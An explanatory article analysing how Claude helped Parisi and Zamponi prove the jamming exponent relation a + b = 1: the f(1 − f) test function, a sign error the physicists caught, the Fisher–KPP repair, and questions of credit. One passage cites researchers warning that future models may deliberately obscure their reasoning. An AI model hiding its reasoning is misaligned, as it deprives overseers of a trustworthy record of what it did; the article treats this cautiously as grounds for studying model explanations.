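Requiring D to appear and the integrals to converge left no freedom in φ to adjust the coefficient of N. If the identity had contained D − 3N, it would still have been true but would not have helped, because stability requires D = 2N. This raises the question of whether the 2 was luck.

The general formula for φ shows why f(1 − f) is a natural choice. If we ignore convergence and set φ = f², the last two terms of the formula become −2cf²(1 − f) + c(f′)², which integrate to c(D − 2N). This is the combination from the stability condition, with the right factor. The other term in f(1 − f) is f itself, which has zero second derivative with respect to f and adds only a multiple of K.

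The function f² does this because the condition D = 2N comes from differentiating the marginal-stability integral over P with respect to the level y, and near h = 0 the integrand is P multiplied by f², up to a constant and a factor that tends to 1. Computing the derivative involves the same cancellations as Claude's proof, because the drift that carries P from one level to the next also appears in the equation for the curvature of the free energy.

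So the derivation of D = 2N already amounted to using f² as a test function in the equation for the distribution. In the scaling equations f² is not allowed, because it tends to 1 on the left. Subtracting it from f gives f(1 − f), which vanishes at both ends. This introduces an extra term with K, and that term contains a + b.

This makes the step look smaller than it does in the preprint, where f(1 − f) seems to come from nowhere. It was one modification away from a calculation that the 2014 theorists had done themselves. But they did not make that modification in the years that followed, and the similarity between the two calculations is much easier to see with both in hand.

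### Why the physicists had missed it

Parisi and Zamponi write that they expected a deep, hidden relationship between p₁ and J, and that they neglected a conceptually simple case because the many algebraic cancellations made it hard to see. Zamponi told Physics World that they had spent years looking for a complicated solution, such as a hidden symmetry, when the answer was "right there in front of us".

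The relation a + b = 1 connects two theories of jamming that start from different physics. Live Science reports that Zamponi and his colleagues thought linking them might require entirely new physical concepts, which was a reasonable expectation. A theorist who expects this has little reason to try multiplying the equation for p₁ by one function after another.

They were also partly right about p₁ and J. The two functions are directly connected, because after the integrations by parts, the terms that act on ξ are the same diffusion and drift terms that appear in the equation for f, which comes from J. But this connection is between their equations and does not give a formula for one function in terms of the other. It appears only after moving the derivatives off p₁ and differentiating the equation for J twice, and neither operation looks promising alone.

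Specialists in differential equations routinely perform both operations. Zamponi told Live Science that a pure mathematician working full time on such equations might well have spotted the solution, and that Claude gave the two physicists access to formal skills just outside their usual field. The derivation supports his view, since it uses no new mathematical technique. The hard part is knowing which function to try and carrying the algebra far enough to see the terms cancel.

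### Claude's account of how it found the step

Parisi asked Claude how it had found the proof, and Claude answered that it had worked backwards from the desired result.

The mathematics is consistent with working backwards from the result. Someone who wants to prove a + b = 1 and has the condition D = 2N needs an identity with D − 2N on one side and a multiple of 1 − a − b on the other. The last term of the general formula shows that D requires a quadratic function of f, convergence fixes the zeros of that function, and the rest is algebra. This is an efficient way to find f(1 − f), and quite possibly how a mathematician would find it.

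But Claude could have found f(1 − f) in other ways, and the finished proof would be the same. It could have seen f²(1 − f) and (f′)² in the stability condition and tried the simplest function of f that vanishes at both ends. It could also have taken the expression from the equation for f, where it appears as soon as one simplifies. That equation resembles a standard one in population biology, where the same product describes growth that slows as a population fills its habitat, so Claude had very probably seen the expression many times in training.

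Claude's answer doesn't establish which of these routes Claude took, because the conversation already contained the proof by the time Parisi asked. A mathematician who had read only the proof could have given the same answer. One can check that the strategy Claude described works, but the answer is only weak evidence that Claude used it.

Researchers have raised doubts even about the reasoning that models write down while they work on a problem. According to McGill University's *Expert* (2025), a notice offering journalists an expert to interview, 40 AI researchers, including some from Meta and OpenAI, warned in a joint position paper that future systems may stop putting their reasoning into words or may deliberately obscure it. This warning does not measure how accurate any model's explanations are, and it gives no reason to think that Claude's answer to Parisi was false. It does suggest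 caution about treating a model's words as a record of what happened inside it.

Text that Claude wrote before it had the proof could be better evidence for its account, because hindsight would not have influenced it. Such text might include failed attempts with other test functions, or a line stating that the identity should contain D − 2N.

An experiment could go further by giving Opus 4.7 the two equations many times and asking for a relation between a, b and c, with the condition D = 2N included in only half of the trials. If the model works backwards from that condition, it should choose f(1 − f) much less often without it. If it chose f(1 − f) just as often, the more likely source would be a familiar expression in the equation for f. Parisi and Zamponi report no such experiment, and a single conversation cannot replace one.

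## The error in the first draft and how it was repaired

With the stability condition D = 2N, the integral identity becomes (1 − a − b)K = 0, which gives a + b = 1 only if K is not zero. Claude's first draft also argued that K is not zero, but half of that argument was wrong.

Zamponi first read Claude's proof on an airplane. He told Live Science that Parisi had sent him the LaTeX file while he was travelling, and that he could see immediately that the core idea was correct. Physics World reports that the initial version contained minor mathematical errors and needed several rounds of refinement and checking. The error about K did not affect the identity, but a small correction could not fix it.

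### Why K must not be zero

K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f). f(1 − f) is positive where f is between 0 and 1, and negative where f is below 0 or above 1. If f dipped below 0 somewhere, the negative contribution could cancel the rest of the integral, making K zero. The identity would then read 0 = 0, which holds for any a and b. This would be a strange coincidence, but a proof has to exclude it.

To prove that K is positive, it is enough to show that f stays between 0 and 1 and that p₁ is positive everywhere. The integrand is then never negative. Since f is continuous and goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, it must equal 1/2 somewhere. Near that point f(1 − f) is close to 1/4 and p₁ is positive, so that part of the integral is positive, and therefore so is K.

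### Why p₁ is positive everywhere

The function p₁ comes from a probability, so it cannot be negative. If it were zero wherever f(1 − f) is positive, K would vanish. Parisi and Zamponi rule this out by showing that p₁ is never zero.

Suppose p₁ were zero at some point. Its slope there would also have to be zero, because a curve that reaches zero at an angle crosses it and becomes negative. In the equation for p₁, every term except the second derivative contains p₁ or p₁′ as a factor, so p₁″ must be zero there too. This already rules out a curve like t², which touches zero with zero slope but has a second derivative of 2.

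By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a linear equation of this kind has exactly one solution with a given value and slope at a given point. If both are zero, that solution is zero everywhere. Since p₁ follows power laws with positive coefficients at its two ends, it is not the zero solution, so it never reaches zero.

The point t = 0 needs a check because the step function jumps there. From left to right across this point, the term −cHp₁ in the equation jumps by +cp₁. The second derivative of J jumps by 2/c, so the term −(c²/2)p₁J″ jumps by −cp₁. The two jumps cancel, so p₁ has a continuous second derivative and the argument also works at t = 0.

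### The upper bound, and the same argument upside down

That leaves the bounds on f. At a turning point f′ is zero, so the two terms with f′ drop out of the equation for f and leave

f″ = −2f(1 − f).

The height of a turning point therefore determines whether it can be a maximum or a minimum.

Lemma 10 in the preprint uses this to show that f never exceeds 1. Since f tends to 1 on the left and to 0 on the right, a curve that rose above 1 would have a highest point at some finite t, where the second derivative could not be positive. But the formula gives a positive second derivative there for any value of f above 1. If f were 1.1, for example, it would give −2 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = +0.22. Such a highest point therefore cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning a maximum principle.

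Claude's draft then applied the same argument to a minimum to try to show that f never falls below 0. A curve that fell below 0 would have a lowest point at some finite t, where the second derivative cannot be negative. The argument would therefore reach a contradiction only if the formula gave a negative number there. At f = −0.1 it gives −2 × (−0.1) × 1.1 = +0.22, which is consistent with a minimum. Zamponi rejected the step, and Claude admitted that it had made a sign error.

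| Height of the turning point | f″ = −2f(1 − f) | Can it be a maximum? | Can it be a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.22 | no | yes |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | yes | no |
| −0.1 | +0.22 | no | yes |

The proof that f stays below 1 does not carry over to the lower bound, that f stays above 0, because turning a graph upside down exchanges maxima and minima. The function g = 1 − f obeys the same equation as f except that the product term has the opposite sign. The mistake is easy to make because f(1 − f) has the same value, −0.11, at f = 1.1 and f = −0.1, and the two bounds look like mirror images.

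Nor can a better argument of the same type replace it, as a simplified example suggests. Without its two terms in f′, the equation for f has the exact solution

f = 1 − 1.5/cosh²(t/√2).

This curve is close to 1 at both ends and dips to −0.5 at t = 0, where the formula for turning points correctly gives f″ = +1.5. The curve shows that an equation with this product term can have solutions with a negative dip, although it doesn't solve the jamming problem, in which f has to go to 0 on the right. By the argument of Lemma 10, no solution of this equation that levels off at 1 on both sides can have a bump above 1.

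### Parisi's reframing

In the transcript, Parisi points out that the equation for J has many solutions, and that most of them make f cross zero. The proof therefore has to show that the physical solution does not. He suggests going back to the full flow equations, before the scaling limit that produces the equation for J.

Correcting the sign could not save the draft, because the unwanted solutions obey the same equation as the physical one, and J goes to 1 and 0 at the two ends in all of them. Any argument that uses only the equation and these end values applies equally to every solution, so it cannot show that f stays above 0. The draft's argument used nothing else, so it would have proved something false. It also needed information about where the physical solution comes from.

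Parisi and Zamponi number the solutions J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on by how many times f crosses zero. The physical solution is J₀, for which f never crosses zero.

The 2014 theorists had not mentioned these other solutions. In *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension* (2013), they wrote that the shooting method "leads to a unique solution for each value of c". Their result is probably compatible with the existence of other solutions, because a program that always starts its search in the same area can find the same solution every time.

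The preprint states without proof that the family of solutions exists. The repaired proof does not depend on this, because it shows that the physical f stays between 0 and 1 whether or not other solutions exist. The family matters only because it explains why the equation for J is the wrong place to look for a proof.

Parisi and Zamponi write that the model corrected the inconsistencies in the early version "by itself". But in this case Parisi had told it where to look, which matters for dividing the credit.

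### Going back to the full flow

J is only the limiting shape of a function ĵ(y, h), which does the same smoothing at every level y of the hierarchy. For large y it takes the form

ĵ(y, h) = −(c/2y) J(t), with t proportional to h y^b.

The full theory has an equation for how ĵ changes from one level to the next. The calculation starts at the narrowest basins, where y is largest, and works outwards to the widest, where y is 1. Physicists call this a flow, and one can think of it as a process in time during which y decreases.

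The flow has a known starting point. At jamming, where y has no upper limit, ĵ is zero at infinite y. At a high but finite pressure, ĵ starts small but nonzero. The equation for J does not include this starting value, because it describes only the shape ĵ has taken by the time the flow reaches the scaling regime.

The repair extends f to the whole flow by defining

F(y, h) = H(−h) − γ(y) ĵ″(y, h).

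Here γ(y) determines the basin sizes and falls as y^(−c) for large y, and the primes are derivatives with respect to h. Inserting the limiting form of ĵ cancels all the powers of y, because 2b = 1 + c, and leaves H(−t) + (c/2)J″. So F becomes f in the scaling regime.

Proposition 11 gives the equation for F. Writing |γ̇| for the rate at which γ falls as y increases, it reads

−∂F/∂y = (|γ̇|/2y) F″ + |γ̇| (ĵ′ − hH(−h)/γ) F′ + (|γ̇|/γ) F(1 − F).

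The minus sign on the left is there because the flow runs towards smaller y.

The equation for f is this equation written in the scaled variable t, which is why the product f(1 − f) appears there too.

### Growth and diffusion

An equation of this kind has been familiar to biologists since 1937. Ronald Fisher used it that year to describe how an advantageous gene spreads, and Andrey Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov studied a more general version in the same year. It is called the Fisher–KPP equation after the four of them, and in its simplest form it is

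∂u/∂s = u″ + u(1 − u),

where s is time and u is the share of the population that carries the gene at a given place. The term u″ describes diffusion: carriers move about, which evens out differences between neighbouring places. The term u(1 − u) describes growth. It is zero where nobody has the gene, largest where half the population has it, and zero again where everybody does.

Suppose at first everyone in the left half of the habitat carries the gene and no one in the right half does. Migration blurs the sharp boundary into a smooth front, and growth pushes the front to the right. The share of carriers always stays between 0 and 1.

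In the jamming problem, F takes the place of the share u, h is the position in the habitat, and decreasing y corresponds to passing time. The starting condition is the one just described, since F with ĵ equal to zero is the step H(−h), which is 1 for negative h and 0 for positive h. The equation for F differs from the simplest form in two ways that don't affect the bounds. Its coefficients change with y, and it has an extra drift term with F′, which shifts the pattern sideways.

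### Why F stays between 0 and 1

Proposition 12 states that if F starts between 0 and 1, it stays there throughout the flow. The idea is to look at the first moment when F could leave this range.

To fall below 0, F would first have to reach 0 from above at some h. It would have a minimum there, so F′ would be zero and the drift term would vanish. The growth term would also vanish because F is zero, leaving only diffusion. At a minimum F″ is zero or positive, so diffusion can only raise F or leave it unchanged, and F cannot fall below 0. Similarly, F cannot rise above 1, because at a maximum where F equals 1, drift and growth again vanish and diffusion can only lower F or leave it unchanged.

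Both halves of the argument now work because they apply where F is exactly 0 or 1, and the growth term is zero there. The failed argument was about whether a minimum already below 0 could exist, while the flow argument is about how F could reach one from a start with no negative values.

The growth term also shows where the unwanted solutions come from. The product F(1 − F) is −0.11 at both F = 1.1 and F = −0.1, so growth lowers F in both cases. Above 1, growth pushes F back towards 1, and diffusion does the same at a maximum, so a bump cannot last. Below 0, growth pushes F further down, while diffusion pulls it up at a minimum. These two effects can balance, which allows a negative dip to last. But growth can only deepen an existing dip, and a flow that starts from the step has none.

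Parisi and Zamponi call their argument for Proposition 12 a sketch, because "either raises F or leaves it unchanged" is slightly too weak. If F is momentarily unchanged at 0, it might still fall afterwards. The usual remedy is to add a small margin and track F + ετ instead of F, where ε is a tiny positive number and τ is the amount by which y has decreased since the start. If this sum can never become negative, however small ε is, then F cannot either.

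For the lower bound, the margin ετ is sufficient only while τ is small, because when F + ετ reaches 0, F is already slightly negative and growth lowers it further by an amount that increases with τ. One can apply the argument to successive short stretches of the flow, or choose a margin that grows exponentially with τ. Either fix is routine. The preprint also leaves to textbooks the routine check that F continues to approach 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right. Without this, F could become negative infinitely far away without having a lowest point at any finite h.

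Since F stays between 0 and 1 at every level, its limit f does as well. This assumes that F approaches f in the scaling regime, as the 2014 theory also assumes. The theorists had some numerical support for that assumption. They solved the flow with a hierarchy of 100 levels and values of y up to 10,000, and plotted ĵ, divided by its value on the far left, against h y^b. As y increased, the curves approached the J that they had found by shooting. So the flow appears to select the solution they had already used for the exponents.

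The flow gives both bounds on f at once, so the proof no longer needs Lemma 10. Parisi and Zamponi kept the lemma anyway. It is shorter than the flow argument, and it applies to every solution of the equation for J, which shows that the other solutions can fail only below 0.

In the final step, Parisi and Zamponi refer to the "monotone passage" of f from 1 to 0, meaning that f decreases throughout. They have not shown this, and K > 0 does not require it, but it follows from the bounds and the formula for turning points. Every turning point between 0 and 1 is a maximum. If f came down from 1 and later had a maximum, it would need a minimum first, and that minimum can't lie between 0 and 1. It can't lie exactly at 0 either, because a solution whose value and slope are both zero at the same point is zero everywhere.

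### What the numerical solution had already shown

The numerical solution was already enough to believe the result. In it, f lies between 0 and 1, and Parisi and Zamponi write that this leaves "no problem in concluding that K > 0". They went further because they wanted a fully analytic proof.

Numerical evidence is also much stronger for K > 0 than for a + b = 1. Because a + b = 1 is an exact equality, a calculation to ten or even thirty digits cannot exclude a difference in the next digit. The inequality K > 0 holds by a wide margin. Where f passes through 1/2, the product f(1 − f) is 1/4, so errors in the tenth digit of f or p₁ cannot make the integral zero or negative. Neither can a dip in f too small for the program to detect. If f were −10⁻¹⁰ over some short stretch, the bound f ≥ 0 would be false, but K would hardly change.

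One could have proved a + b = 1 using the identity and a computer calculation of K with guaranteed error bounds. The repair needs no such calculation, and it shows that f lies between 0 and 1 because of how the flow begins.

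## How the proof was checked, edited and published

Once the positivity step was sound, Parisi and Zamponi had a complete proof, but it was scattered over a long conversation. They report that they asked Claude to write it up and then edited the draft "to improve accuracy and readability".

### From Claude's file to the preprint

The file that Zamponi read on his flight was in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most physics papers. He told Live Science that the moment "significantly shifted my perspective" on what such models can achieve in theoretical physics. A reader can judge the central idea in one sitting by checking whether the terms cancel in the calculation with f(1 − f), which takes about a page, but the rest needed more time.

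Accounts differ on how flawed the early version was. Parisi and Zamponi mention "some inconsistencies", and Physics World calls the errors minor. Lee reports "a lot of errors", but the press statement Lee quotes mentions only errors and "several rounds of verification and revision by the authors". However, "minor" understates the sign error, which left half of the positivity step without a proof.

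The physicists sent their objections back to Opus 4.7 and used Sonnet 4.6 to refine minor steps. This was efficient, but a model correcting its own work is not an independent check, and a second model from the same company adds little independence. The assurance that the proof was correct came from a careful reading by two people who had known these equations for over a decade.

Claude also corrected a collaborator's slip in an asymptotic formula, which describes how a function behaves far out on the line. Such slips are easy to make. On the far right, for example, J decays roughly as exp(−kt²) for some number k. Each derivative multiplies this by about −2kt, so the diffusion term (c/2)J″ is about 2ck²t²J and the term −b t J′ is about 2bkt²J. The two balance only if k = b/c. On the far left, the step function changes b to b − c, and the rate at which J approaches 1 drops to (b − c)/c. Anyone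 who forgets the step there gets the wrong rate, but can find the mistake by substituting the formula back into the equation.

While editing, the physicists removed parts of Claude's draft that they considered obscure and unnecessary for the proof. The preprint still has two theorems, two propositions, five lemmas and four remarks. It also contains at least one superfluous phrase. In the proof of the integral identity, Parisi and Zamponi write that the last simplification uses the fact that the step function equals its own square. That fact is needed earlier, to derive the equation for f, but not here, because the step function appears twice with opposite signs and has already cancelled. The phrase doesn't affect the proof and may be left over from a longer draft.

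### Publication

Parisi and Zamponi posted the preprint on 2 June 2026. The article appeared on 1 July as number 073301 in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment*, which had also published the 2014 theory.

The article kept the preprint's title. It also seems to have kept the informal passage in which the authors ask why they had missed the proof, since Lee linked to the journal article the day it came out and quotes from that passage.

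The two dates are 29 days apart. If the authors submitted the article when they posted the preprint, the referees had less than a month to review it, which is short for a mathematical proof in general but reasonable for this one.

Zamponi told Physics World that language models also encourage poor, pseudo-scientific papers, which strain peer review, and that "we desperately need to figure out how to filter and review this influx". His own paper was easy to review because it made a precise claim that everyone in the field already believed, its derivation was short, and both authors could judge every line before a referee saw it.

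### What the theorem takes as given

The "analytic proof" mentioned in the abstract is a derivation with pen and paper instead of a numerical calculation. Its core meets the ordinary standard of mathematics. It shows that a + b = 1 if J solves its equation with f between 0 and 1, if p₁ is positive, solves its own equation and follows the right power laws, and if b = (1 + c)/2 and D = 2N. This is a statement about two differential equations, and its truth doesn't depend on their connection to spheres.

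The connection with spheres is where the assumptions enter. Parisi and Zamponi list them openly, partly in a section headed "What is and is not in this paper":

- **The fullRSB solution exists.** The function γ(y), which determines the basin sizes, enters the equations for ĵ and for the distribution P. An integral over P in turn determines γ. Nobody has proved that a set of functions satisfying all these conditions exists for hard spheres, or that there is only one.
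- **The scaling regime is real.** The theory assumes that for large y the distribution near h = 0 takes the form y^a p₁(t), and that ĵ has a similar form. The 2014 theorists justified this by analysis and confirmed it numerically. A mathematician would want a bound on the error at each y.
- **The flow reaches the scaling limit.** The Fisher–KPP argument keeps F between 0 and 1 at every level. To conclude the same about f, one also needs F to settle into the shape f as y grows. The authors write of this last proof, "We have not undertaken this."

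The derivation of D = 2N shows why error bounds would matter. In the 2014 theory, before the limit is taken, y exactly equals γ/2 times a ratio of two integrals over P. Inserting the scaling forms turns this expression into y^(2b − c) D/(2N). Since 2b − c = 1, the powers of y cancel and leave D = 2N. This result is exact only if the corrections to the scaling forms vanish throughout the region that contributes to the integrals, which the numerical results strongly support but do not prove.

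The proof uses the replica method, which treats the number of copies of a system as a continuous variable. Mathematicians have no general justification for this, so a fully rigorous theorem about spheres in infinite dimension would require much more than repairing a paragraph or two.

The proof also has smaller gaps that an expert could fill quickly. The flow argument starts from infinite y, where the pressure is infinite. A careful version would start at finite pressure, show that F lies between 0 and 1 there, and then let the pressure grow. Parisi and Zamponi also check that f is smooth at t = 0, where the step jumps, but omit the corresponding check for F at h = 0. The same calculation works there, since the jump in ĵ″ cancels the jump of the step and the two contributions to the jump in F′ cancel each other.

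None of this casts doubt on a + b = 1 as a property of the equations. If the physical assumptions were wrong, the equations would describe something other than spheres. If the equations had no solution with the required properties, the core statement would be true but apply to nothing. The numerical solution makes that very unlikely, and a computer calculation with guaranteed error bounds might rule it out.

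### How much mathematicians have proved about spin glasses

For comparison, Parisi and Zamponi point to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. Parisi originally devised his scheme for this model. The mathematicians Michel Talagrand and Dmitry Panchenko later made the solution rigorous, and Talagrand's proof of Parisi's formula for the free energy appeared in 2006, about 25 years after the formula.

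The formula gives the free energy as an optimum over possible hierarchies, so proving it left open what the best hierarchy looks like and whether it is "full". Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, settled this for every temperature below the transition when there is no external magnetic field. The overlap measures how closely two configurations of the spins agree. Lopatto proved that its distribution covers an unbroken interval from zero up to a largest value, with a smooth density in between and a finite share of the weight at the top.

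The main difficulty was to rule out gaps, where the hierarchy jumps from one level to another. If there were a gap, the conditions for an optimum would force the second derivative of a certain function to change from positive to negative. Lopatto shows that whenever this second derivative is zero, the third derivative is positive, so the second derivative can only change from negative to positive. The proof that f never exceeds 1 is similar. A bump above 1 would require one sign at a particular point, but the equation gives the opposite sign.

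Lopatto posted this proof in July 2026, six weeks after the jamming preprint, and revised it several times, most recently in October. So even for the model that Parisi started from, a proof that the hierarchy is full throughout the low-temperature phase is very new. Parisi and Zamponi assume the corresponding statement for spheres. Mathematicians can't simply carry the spin-glass proofs over, because the ban on overlapping spheres introduces a step function that the spin-glass equations don't have.

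### Checking it by hand

A reader who accepts the starting equations can check the proof in an afternoon. Deriving the integral identity takes two differentiations of the equation for J, four integrations by parts and one use of the chain rule. p₁ is never zero, by a standard theorem about linear equations. No step relies on a long computer search or a chain of recent papers.

The longest remaining calculation is the equation for F. One differentiates the flow equation for ĵ twice with respect to h and replaces ĵ″ by (H − F)/γ, where H is now the step in h. Most terms immediately become the diffusion and drift terms. Three are left over, and apart from a common factor they add up to

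2H(H − F) − (H − F)² − (H − F).

The first term comes from the repulsion between spheres, the second from the square of ĵ′, and the last from the change of γ with y. For positive h, the step is 0 and the sum is F − F², or F(1 − F). For negative h, the step is 1 and the sum is 2(1 − F) − (1 − F)² − (1 − F), which also equals F(1 − F). The growth term is therefore the same for both signs of h, which justifies the Fisher–KPP comparison.

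A referee can check the proof in an afternoon, which is much easier than checking a hundred pages of machine-written argument. An error in the algebra should be fairly easy to find, and the numerical solution provides a separate test of each formula. That afternoon wouldn't be enough to check the 2014 derivation of the starting equations, which is long and which the proof takes as given.

### What a check in Lean would add

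Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks every step of a proof written in it against the rules of logic. Bucci describes a scale of increasingly strict checks, on which Parisi and Zamponi's proof is one stage before translation into a language like Lean.

The core statement would be a good candidate for Lean, whose library already includes integration by parts and the theorem used for p₁. Formalizing it would mainly help by exposing hypotheses that human readers supply without noticing. For example, integration by parts over the whole line leaves products such as p₁′ξ at the two ends, and the proof must show that they vanish. Parisi and Zamponi justify this by noting that p₁ grows only as a power while ξ and ξ′ vanish extremely fast. But the products also involve p₁′, which could be large even if p₁ follows a power law, because p₁ could have tiny, very steep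 ripples. The equation for p₁ rules out such ripples, and any analyst would accept this without seeing the argument, but a Lean proof would have to include it.

The flow argument would take more work, because it needs a maximum principle on an infinite line with a drift that grows in proportion to h. Someone would have to prove the step from F to f before anyone could formalise it.

A formal check in Lean would also accept a correct proof about a mistyped equation like Parisi's, so a person would still have to compare the formal statement with the 2014 theory. For a + b = 1, where the algebra is short and the numbers agree, formalisation would add only a little confidence. It would be more useful for the missing convergence proofs, where intuition is less reliable.

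### Outside scrutiny and further work

The press coverage includes no independent assessment of the proof. Lee, Live Science and Physics World quote only Zamponi on whether it is right, and Bucci explains why such a proof is possible but doesn't test this one. Physics World also belongs to IOP Publishing, which publishes the journal. The article's outside scrutiny therefore came mainly from the journal's referees. That would be too little for a long and intricate proof, but anyone who doubts this result can redo the calculation.

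Zamponi's next project, about spheres that are placed at random and never move, draws more on the way the proof was produced than on its result. He told Physics World that this process ends when no further sphere fits, without the collective rearrangement that leads to jamming. Its geometry matters for designing error-correcting codes, but the process does not involve the relation a + b = 1.

The identity could be useful in other problems. Zamponi describes jamming as a constraint satisfaction problem in which the positions of the spheres are the variables and the rule against overlaps supplies the constraints. In a neural network, the connection strengths are the variables and the examples to be learned are the constraints. The network can classify every example correctly when there are few, but as the number grows it reaches a transition beyond which it must make errors. The proof of a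 + b = 1 uses only the scaling equations, the stability condition, the bounds on f and the positivity of p₁, so it applies to any system of this kind whose transition leads to the same equations and conditions.

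## What it means to say that Claude supplied the key idea

Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" behind the proof belonged to the AI. That could mean that Claude proposed the decisive step, that it did so without a hint, that the step was new, or that Claude produced the whole proof. There is strong evidence that Claude proposed the step and that nobody had suggested it. Whether the step was new depends on whether "the step" refers to the technique or to its use in these equations. Claude drafted most of the proof but did not produce all of it.

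### Which step was decisive?

Parisi and Zamponi list two additions to the 2014 theory. One is the integral identity, which comes from the test function f(1 − f). The other is the Fisher–KPP argument, which shows that K is not zero. They call the choice of a suitable test function "the crucial idea", but also write that "the only tricky point" is to verify that K is not zero.

One could argue that the physicists deserve more of the credit, because Claude's draft failed at the tricky point and Parisi told the model where to look for the repair. If that point was the hard part of the proof, then perhaps Claude supplied only the easy part.

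The Fisher–KPP argument was tricky, but the decisive step was the test function that gave the identity. Without the Fisher–KPP argument, the physicists would still have had the identity and a numerical solution in which f plainly stays between 0 and 1, and most physicists would have considered a + b = 1 explained. If they had found the Fisher–KPP argument but not the identity, nobody would have had a reason to care whether K is zero, because K matters only as a factor in the identity.

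The evidence that the key idea came from Claude is mostly the testimony of Parisi and Zamponi, who wrote that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". Their testimony is unusually credible because they could have published the calculation as their own without readers noticing. It takes about a page in its finished form, and a physicist could have written all of it.

The researchers had something to gain from crediting Claude with the key idea, because a Nobel laureate solving an old puzzle with AI gets coverage in newspapers that rarely write about critical exponents. But the preprint lists only universities and research institutes as their affiliations, not Anthropic. They also deposited the conversations, so anyone who suspects exaggeration can check them.

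The simple resolution in the proof is the integral identity, which was already in Claude's first draft. The later work made the proof longer and more complicated, because it replaced a short, wrong argument about K with a correct one that needs the full flow equations. In Lee's account, Claude's approach seemed to be a step in the right direction, and the physicists pursued it until they reached a surprisingly simple resolution. This gives the physicists too much credit for the simple part.

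### Did anyone hint at it?

Claude started working on jamming because Parisi asked it for a proof, so "unprompted" can only mean that nobody suggested how the proof should go.

The physicists' question was arguably a large part of the achievement. In 2014 somebody had to notice that two of the computed numbers added up to 1, and to see that this was the same statement as Wyart's relation, which made it worth explaining. The authors then gave Claude the equations in their simplest form and the condition D = 2N, which is half of what the identity requires. Without a target, Claude might have derived any number of true but useless relations between integrals from the same equations.

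All this is true, but the physicists had the question, the equations and the condition for more than a decade without finding the proof. So something else was missing, and Claude supplied it. It's also hard to see how they could have hinted at the test function, even by accident, since they write that they "have not even tried" this approach.

Parisi's best-known comment, roughly "the AI had the idea, but I steered it" in English, seems to suggest the opposite. The item on Zazoom takes it from the headline of a 2 July 2026 article on Orizzontescuola, an Italian news site about schools. That article reports on an interview Parisi gave to the newspaper la Repubblica. Most readers have therefore seen the remark in a headline about another outlet's interview, and an editor may have shortened or sharpened it.

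The Italian verb is *instradare*, which means to set someone on the right path. Parisi could have meant the numerical work at the beginning, the request for a proof, or his suggestion about K. None of these involves a hint about f(1 − f), and in the first half of the same sentence he credits the AI with the idea. La Repubblica's summary of the interview describes a more equal exchange, in which the two sides cued and corrected each other until they had the exact solution. That fairly describes the whole conversation, in which Claude caught Parisi's mistyped equation and Zamponi caught Claude's sign error, but it leaves out who thought of the test function.

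### How minimal was the supervision?

The preprint's phrase "minimal supervision" describes the work on the identity well, but it understates Parisi's help with the positivity step. The authors write that they pointed out inconsistencies, "which the model corrected by itself". But in the transcript, Parisi also explains that most solutions of the equation for J make f cross zero, and suggests going back to the full flow.

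Parisi's comment ruled out every argument of the kind Claude had tried and named the place where a better one might be. If Claude had known only that its argument was wrong, it could have spent a long time trying to mend it. The comment also contained information that Claude could not have found in the 2014 paper. Claude could in principle have discovered the unwanted solutions by running a numerical search from different starting values, but the physicists had asked for the physical solution, and such a search would have been a waste of time for finding that one.

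In the authors' defence, "go back to the full flow" leaves most of the work undone, including defining F, deriving its equation and recognising that equation as one of the Fisher–KPP type. If the preprint is right that Claude made the correction, Claude did all of that. A doctoral student who did as much after one remark from a supervisor would reasonably call the lemma their own work.

The authors may also have undervalued the hint because it took them so little effort. Parisi invented full replica symmetry breaking, and for him the flow is the obvious place to return to when the scaling equations are not enough. His intervention was short, which is perhaps what "minimal" refers to, but it affected the proof more than anything else either physicist said after asking for one. The preprint would have been more exact if it had said that the model found the identity without help, and proved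 K > 0 after the authors had told it where to look.

### Can a standard technique be a new idea?

Multiplying an equation by a test function and integrating is a textbook method. Once one decides to look for a function of f alone that uses D = 2N, the algebra leaves only f(1 − f). Zamponi has conceded that a pure mathematician who works on such equations full time might have spotted the solution. One could conclude that Claude merely applied an old idea.

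Most ideas in mathematics use known techniques in new ways. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Stanislav Pokhozhaev studied a family of nonlinear equations that arise in physics and geometry. He multiplied them by a function that describes how a solution changes when space is stretched, and integrated. This gave an identity showing that, in many cases, the only solution is zero. Integration by parts was already centuries old, but nobody had chosen that multiplier for those equations and drawn that conclusion, and mathematicians named the identity after him. The idea in this method is the choice of function.

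Pokhozhaev's identity proved useful far beyond his original problem, but it is much too early to say the same of f(1 − f). The two are alike only in that each combines a familiar operation with a choice nobody had made for the equations in question. Parisi and Zamponi cite textbooks for the maximum principle but no earlier work for the test function. If someone finds the same step in an older paper on a related equation, the step will look less original, but Claude will still have supplied it in this conversation.

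The long wait for a proof is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Live Science writes that the physicists thought they had tried exhaustively, but their years of attempts went in other directions, so their failure doesn't show how hard this step was. Neither the preprint nor the press coverage mentions a specialist in differential equations who had attempted the proof. The theorem mattered to a fairly small community, mostly physicists who already believed it.

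The authors begin their explanation with "Difficult to say", then say they were looking for something deeper. This suggests that they had the skill to carry out the calculation but lacked a reason to look in the right place.

A physicist may spend an afternoon on a test function that will probably lead nowhere, whereas an AI model can do the algebra in minutes. Zamponi calls AI a "telescope for the mind" and told Physics World that it could let scientists test ideas at unprecedented speed. Whether "core intuition" is the right name for Claude's contribution depends on how it found f(1 − f), though the finished proof is the same either way. The name is slightly generous if Claude's main advantage was that it could quickly try things that experts had dismissed, but it fits if Claude went straight to f(1 − f) by working out what the stability condition required.

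### Bucci's argument, and Zamponi's answer

Enrico Bucci, in a column in Il Foglio, makes the most developed argument that Claude did something other than ordinary discovery. He says the strength of language models is generating propositions under guidance and constraints. People set the initial constraints through the prompt, the definitions, the equations and the stated goal. The possibilities narrow further because each step must agree with the others. The model does not have to perceive or measure anything.

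Bucci lists the choice of test functions, which is exactly what Claude contributed, among the things that a model can generate in this way. The theory also fits because Claude took a method common in one part of mathematics and used it in a part of physics where nobody had tried it. The column's headline credits AI with proving a theorem and the mathematician with explaining why it works.

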